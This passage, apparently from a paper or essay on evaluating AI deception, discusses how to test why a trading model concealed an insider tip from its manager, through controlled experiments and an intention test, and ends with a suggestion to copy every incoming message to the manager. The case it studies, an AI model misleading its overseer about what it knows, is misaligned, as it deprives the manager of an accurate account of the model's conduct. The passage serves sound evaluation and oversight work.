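To support a claim about why the model concealed the tip, an evaluator would need to run controlled experiments. The evaluator would vary what the manager knows while keeping every reminder of the tip the same, ask questions to which the concealing answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, and repeat each version often enough to average out chance. A model that conceals only from managers who can still be misled is responding to the effect of its words. Ward and colleagues' test for intention requires much the same evidence. Even then, the goal of misleading the manager may have come from the prompt, and tracing it to training would require earlier versions of the model and a record of what was rewarded.

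Someone building a trading agent can avoid much of this difficulty by sending the manager a copy of every message the agent receives. The manager then learns about the tip regardless of what the agent reports.
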